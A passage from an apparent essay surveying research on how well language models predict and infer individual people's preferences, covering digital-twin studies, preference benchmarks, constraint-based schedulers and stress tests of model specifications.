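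The best evidence that models can do more comes from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. They had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. The participants also took surveys, and repeated them two weeks later. A language model then had to predict each person's answers to 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. The latest revision of the study uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and gives these results:

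| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| The person's demographic details | 60.4% |
| A short self-description | 59.7% |
| The person's other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and survey answers together | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predictions based on age, sex, race and politics were hardly more accurate than predicting the most common answer for everyone. Using the interview and surveys together closed two thirds of the gap between that baseline and how consistently people repeated their own answers. Park and colleagues also trained a smaller model on other participants' answers to the same questions. It scored 75.2% with the interviews and surveys but only 62.2% with demographic details, so most of the difference in accuracy came from the information about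 the person.

Researchers often divide a model's accuracy by the person's own consistency. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites scores calculated this way from the first version of Park and colleagues' study, 0.83 for the interview alone and 0.86 with the surveys. On the newer figures the combined score would be 0.92, but always predicting the most common answer would score 0.75. A model's accuracy can also exceed the person's consistency. If Nadia answers yes to a certain question nine times in ten, two of her answers will agree 82% of the time, but a model that always predicts yes will be right 90% of the time.

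Some of the correct predictions needed little inference. In their interviews, participants directly stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, a participant who says he is a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Removing a random 80% of each transcript lowered accuracy only from 69.4% to 67.1%, so a fairly short conversation may be enough for this kind of prediction.

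The method failed on five economic games that participants played for real money, in which they decided, for example, how much of a sum to share with a stranger. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.27 when given demographic details and 0.29 when given the interview and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and the participants' own second attempts differed from their first by 0.21. The simulated players stayed too close to the choice that earned the most. This failure matters more for inferring wants than the survey results do, because deciding what to keep and what to give away is more like Ruth's choice of flat than holding an opinion about Congress is.

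### Digital twins

In this literature, a digital twin is a language model that is given a long record of one person's answers and responds in that person's place. The main public collection, Twin-2K-500, holds the answers of 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions. Its creators reported that twins were about 72% accurate on questions left out of the record. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the same people to 19 new studies with 164 measured outcomes, such as whether they would share a news article or apply for a particular job. They gave twins partial credit for near misses, so an answer one point off on a seven-point scale scored 0.83.

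| Information given to the model | Average accuracy | Correlation with the people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| None (random answers) | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| No personal information | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographic details only | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Adding five hundred answers to the demographic details barely improved accuracy, though it did improve the correlation. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people of similar background who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both, and full twins 3 and 5. All four twins are one point off, but only the full twins rank the two people correctly. An agent could use such twins to guess which of her clients minds noise more, but not to find out whether Ruth would pay £55 a month for a garden.

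The twins' answers were also closer to the model's answers without any personal information than to the answers of the people they represented. Using other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not help.

Park and colleagues found the opposite in their survey data. Their best simulations matched the actual person on 73% of questions and the generic answer on 64%. Part of the difference may come from the newer model and their scoring method. I think a more likely cause is how closely what the model had read matched what it had to predict.

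The survey questions were about politics, religion and family, which the interviews and other survey answers also covered, whereas Peng and colleagues used new tasks. The same interviews did not improve the same model's predictions in the economic games, which fits this explanation. But none of these experiments varied the model separately from the distance between the information it was given and what it had to predict.

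LLM twins of real people can roughly reproduce an experiment's average effect without predicting individual answers. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, reconstructed 12 experiments from the Twin-2K-500 data. In one, people responded differently to two descriptions of the same options, with an effect of 0.76 standard deviations among the people and 0.94 among their twins. But among people who saw the same description, the correlation between a person's answer and their twin's was 0.003. The median correlation across the experiments was 0.028. Even a correlation of 0.1 could reduce the variance of an estimate by at most 1%, so such twins could replace hardly any human respondents.

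Language models tend to exaggerate what group membership implies about a person when they have little else to go on. In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) gave four models only demographic details and compared them with simple statistical predictors on Americans' attitudes and the values of people in 63 countries. No model beat the best predictor for individuals, and on the international questions every model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate. In one American example, people's politics explained about 1.5% of the variation in their confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in the models' answers.

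Selecting the relevant parts of a person's record helps somewhat. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) replaced the full transcript with a learned selection of earlier answers relevant to each question. This raised the share of exactly correct predictions by a small model, GPT-5.4-nano, from 57.3% to 62.3% in one wave of the data and from 55.8% to 62.6% in another. However, *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested predictions of personality, found that many models with low average error made nearly the same predictions for everyone.

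### Using what people say, and asking for the rest

Most assistants don't have a two-hour interview to draw on, so they have to infer wants from conversation or ask about them. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (2023) proposed generative active task elicitation, in which the model asks open-ended questions and uses the answers to decide later cases. The elicitation algorithms that compared flats A and C could ask only about criteria on their list, but a language model can ask Ruth what she disliked about her last flat. She may mention noise from the bar downstairs, even though noise wasn't on the list.

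Early tests showed that models often ignored even what people had told them. PrefEval, a benchmark introduced in *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (2025), has 3,000 pairs of a preference and a later question. For example, someone who dislikes fish might ask for a Japanese dish to try. After ten turns of conversation, models followed the preference less than 10% of the time unless the prompt drew attention to it. On a multiple-choice version with four answers, reported in *PREF* (2025), three models from 2024 got 27% to 37% right, when guessing would get 25%. With a reminder to consider the user's preferences, they got 84% to 91%. The models could evidently work out how a preference applied to a question, but usually didn't without a reminder.

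Later benchmarks make the preferences harder to find. *Know Me, Respond to Me* (2025) introduced PersonaMem, in which simulated users change their preferences over time, and *PersonaMem-v2* (2025) added over 1,000 personas who mostly reveal their preferences indirectly. In the latest version, *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a model has to work from a month of activity across social media, a chatbot and a calendar. The best of eight set-ups, which used Claude Opus 4.8, scored 53.7% overall.

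Scores varied widely by task. The best set-up for following changed preferences scored 79.7%, but none scored above 12.5% on warning users about a likely mistake. In one such case, the user asks about a train to Newark, but their calendar shows a flight from JFK airport in New York. Both facts are on record and the conclusion takes one step, as with Ruth's heating bills. The task is hard because nobody tells the model to look for the conflict, and a month of activity contains many pairs of facts that don't matter.

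A model can also apply a preference where it doesn't belong. Ruth may want the cheapest flat for herself, but not when she asks the agent to find one for her elderly mother. *PairPref* (2026) tests for this by pairing the same preference and request with two situations, one where the model should apply the preference and one where it shouldn't.

Language models have been persistently weak at asking people what they want. In *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), models planned trips for simulated travellers who only hinted at their preferences. A traveller who prefers direct flights, for example, might say that he keeps a tight schedule. When models had to choose one option for each part of the trip, the best of them uncovered 26% of the preferences by asking. GPT-4o had the highest score for its choices, 0.33 out of 1. When models could submit several options and get credit for the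 best, GPT-4o's score rose to 0.71 because it had more guesses, even though the share of preferences that came out in its conversations fell from 27% to 15%.

The most informative test, *iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), separates what a model could infer from what it had to ask. Its 130 tasks take place on a simulated phone and involve one invented person with 3,051 recorded activities. If he asks the model to book his usual restaurant for tomorrow, it can identify the restaurant from his past bookings, but it has to ask when he wants to eat and how many people are coming. The table shows results for four of the seven models tested.

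| Model | Tasks fully correct | Inferable choices correct | Ask-only choices correct | Ask-only details asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.7% | 76.3% | 51.3% | 44.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.2% | 74.2% | 41.5% | 25.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 36.2% | 73.0% | 39.3% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 30.0% | 67.5% | 21.1% | 10.6% |

Claude Opus 5 carried out 91.6% of the required operations, such as making a booking, so most of its failures were mistakes like booking the wrong thing. Of the choices that a model could learn only by asking the user, Kimi K3 got far more right than it asked about. The two columns use slightly different averages, but the gap suggests that it often guessed, sometimes correctly. By default, these models ask too little. Telling them to clarify the request first made them ask for more of what they needed and complete more tasks, but they also asked more unnecessary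 questions. This is the trade-off between the value of an answer and the trouble of asking.

The benchmark is easier than real life in one respect. When an invented person's history gave weak or mixed evidence of a preference, Ning and colleagues revised the history until it supported a clear one.

### From a sentence to a constraint

Instead of guessing what follows from a request, a language model can translate the request into formal constraints and leave the deduction to another program. *I Want It That Way* (2023) describes a meeting scheduler that works like this:

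1. The user states a wish in ordinary language.
2. The language model writes a short Python function that checks whether a given time satisfies the wish. It also assigns a priority based on the wording, so "need" gets the top priority, 1, and "if possible" gets 4.
3. An ordinary program tests every candidate time against every function, adds up the weights of the satisfied wishes, and returns the time with the highest total.

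The last step is exact and fast. With 100,000 candidate times and 10,000 constraints it takes under ten seconds.

Suppose Daniel writes that he needs to view a flat after work, on a Thursday if possible. The model writes one function for "after 5 p.m.", with a weight of 4, and one for "on a Thursday", with a weight of 1. The program proposes Thursday at 5.15, which scores the full 5 points. But Daniel works until 5.30 on Thursdays, so he misses the viewing. The program found the best time for the constraints it had, but the model's first function used the wrong finishing time for Daniel's work.

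The translation can also go wrong in the weights. If Daniel adds five mild wishes with a weight of 1 each, a time during working hours that satisfies all five scores 5. A time after work that satisfies none of them scores only the 4 for being after work, so the program picks the time he can't make. By "need", he probably meant that satisfying other wishes couldn't make up for missing this one. Adding weights assumes that it can, as did the agent's weighted average of rent, commute and size.

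In this scheduler, errors come from the translation or from what the user left out, because the search checks every possible time. Without a solver, the deduction can fail too. *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (2024) used GPT-4 to turn travel requests into code for Z3, a program that searches for a plan satisfying every constraint. Models that planned alone, including GPT-4 and OpenAI's o1-preview, had trouble accounting for all the constraints at once. The solver avoids that problem as long as it finishes, and it had up to 30 minutes per request.

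Newer models reason much better than those models, as their results in mathematics show, so a solver may now add less. But better reasoning doesn't supply the time Daniel finishes work. The scheduler's main advantage may be that Daniel can read "after 5 p.m." and correct it before the search begins.

### Verdicts from a written statement of values

Developers also describe in prose how they want their models to behave. OpenAI publishes one such description, the Model Spec. The company's deliberative alignment method, announced in December 2024, trains models to reason about written safety rules before answering. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models relies less on rules and more on explanations of Anthropic's reasons, so that the model can use judgment in cases the text doesn't cover. In each case the model has to work out what a partial description implies,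 though that description mainly covers what the developer wants.

Such texts leave many cases open. A document might ask an assistant to respect people's choices and also to care about their long-term interests. Suppose Ruth wants to give up a secure tenancy for a cheaper room that she could lose at a month's notice, and asks the assistant to help with the letter. The assistant could write it, write it and warn her about the risk, or first try to talk her out of the move. A reasonable reader could use the text to defend any of these responses.

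*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) generated over 300,000 scenarios that force a choice between two values, and collected answers from twelve leading models. Where the models disagreed strongly, their answers violated the specification 5 to 13 times as often. The study traced the problems to contradictory principles, ambiguous wording, and guidance too coarse for ranking two acceptable answers. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that human annotators and training algorithms then have to settle these conflicts, which gives them a lot of discretion over how a model behaves.

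This is another form of the problem of picking one compatible utility function arbitrarily. If the text allows three answers and training has made one of them habitual, the model will give that answer as confidently as if the text required it. Comparing models can expose such cases, because models from different developers tend to have different habitual answers. Agreement is weaker evidence that the text requires an answer, because twelve models trained on much the same books and websites may share a habitual answer that the text allows but doesn't require.

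The scenarios were also designed to be hard, so they don't show how often ordinary requests run into these gaps. Developers can still fix the gaps that matter. *Stress-Testing Model Specs* recommends sending the cases with the most disagreement back to the people who wrote the spec, who can decide what they want and add it.

### What the guesses are checked against

These studies score models against very different records of what people want. Park and colleagues and Peng and colleagues compared models' output with real people's answers. In UserBench and iPrefBench, the researchers decided what the simulated user wanted. These two benchmarks can show that a model missed a clue or failed to ask, but not how often real people leave such clues.

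PersonaMem-v3 is further removed from any person, although it starts from real activity. To protect privacy, its source data consists of synthetic users, each drawn from the pooled histories of about ten people with similar interests. GPT-5.5 inferred what each synthetic user liked, and Jiang and colleagues kept the preferences that many separate events supported. But repetition doesn't always settle what a user wants. A user who keeps watching videos about hair loss may be worried about his own hair, or he may be a barber, and fifty more videos would support both explanations equally well. Because he is synthetic, nobody can ask him which is right. A high score on these preferences therefore shows that a model interprets the evidence as GPT-5.5 does.

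Even a real person's answers may not reflect what she wants. If researchers score Ruth's twin against the choice she makes before adding up the bills, it is marked right for looking only at the rents, as she does, and wrong for applying her rule about monthly cost. Peng and colleagues found that twins tended to give more rational and better-informed answers than the people they modelled, and they rightly count this as a distortion if the aim is to predict behaviour. If the aim is to find out what people want, some of those differences might be improvements, but researchers can't tell which from the scores.

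To find out, researchers would also need to record what Ruth chooses after she has seen the bills but before she sees the model's answer. Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, in which people reconsidered choices that broke their own rules, shows roughly how to do this. Researchers could then test whether a model can predict the reconsidered choices from the original ones. None of the studies of twins described here ran such a test.

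Testing how models handle unsettled wants would require a different benchmark, because every missing preference in UserBench and iPrefBench has a definite value that the simulated user can reveal. If Ruth has no ranking between the garden and her sister, the correct response is to say so and leave the choice to her. Neither benchmark would penalize a model for inventing a ranking.
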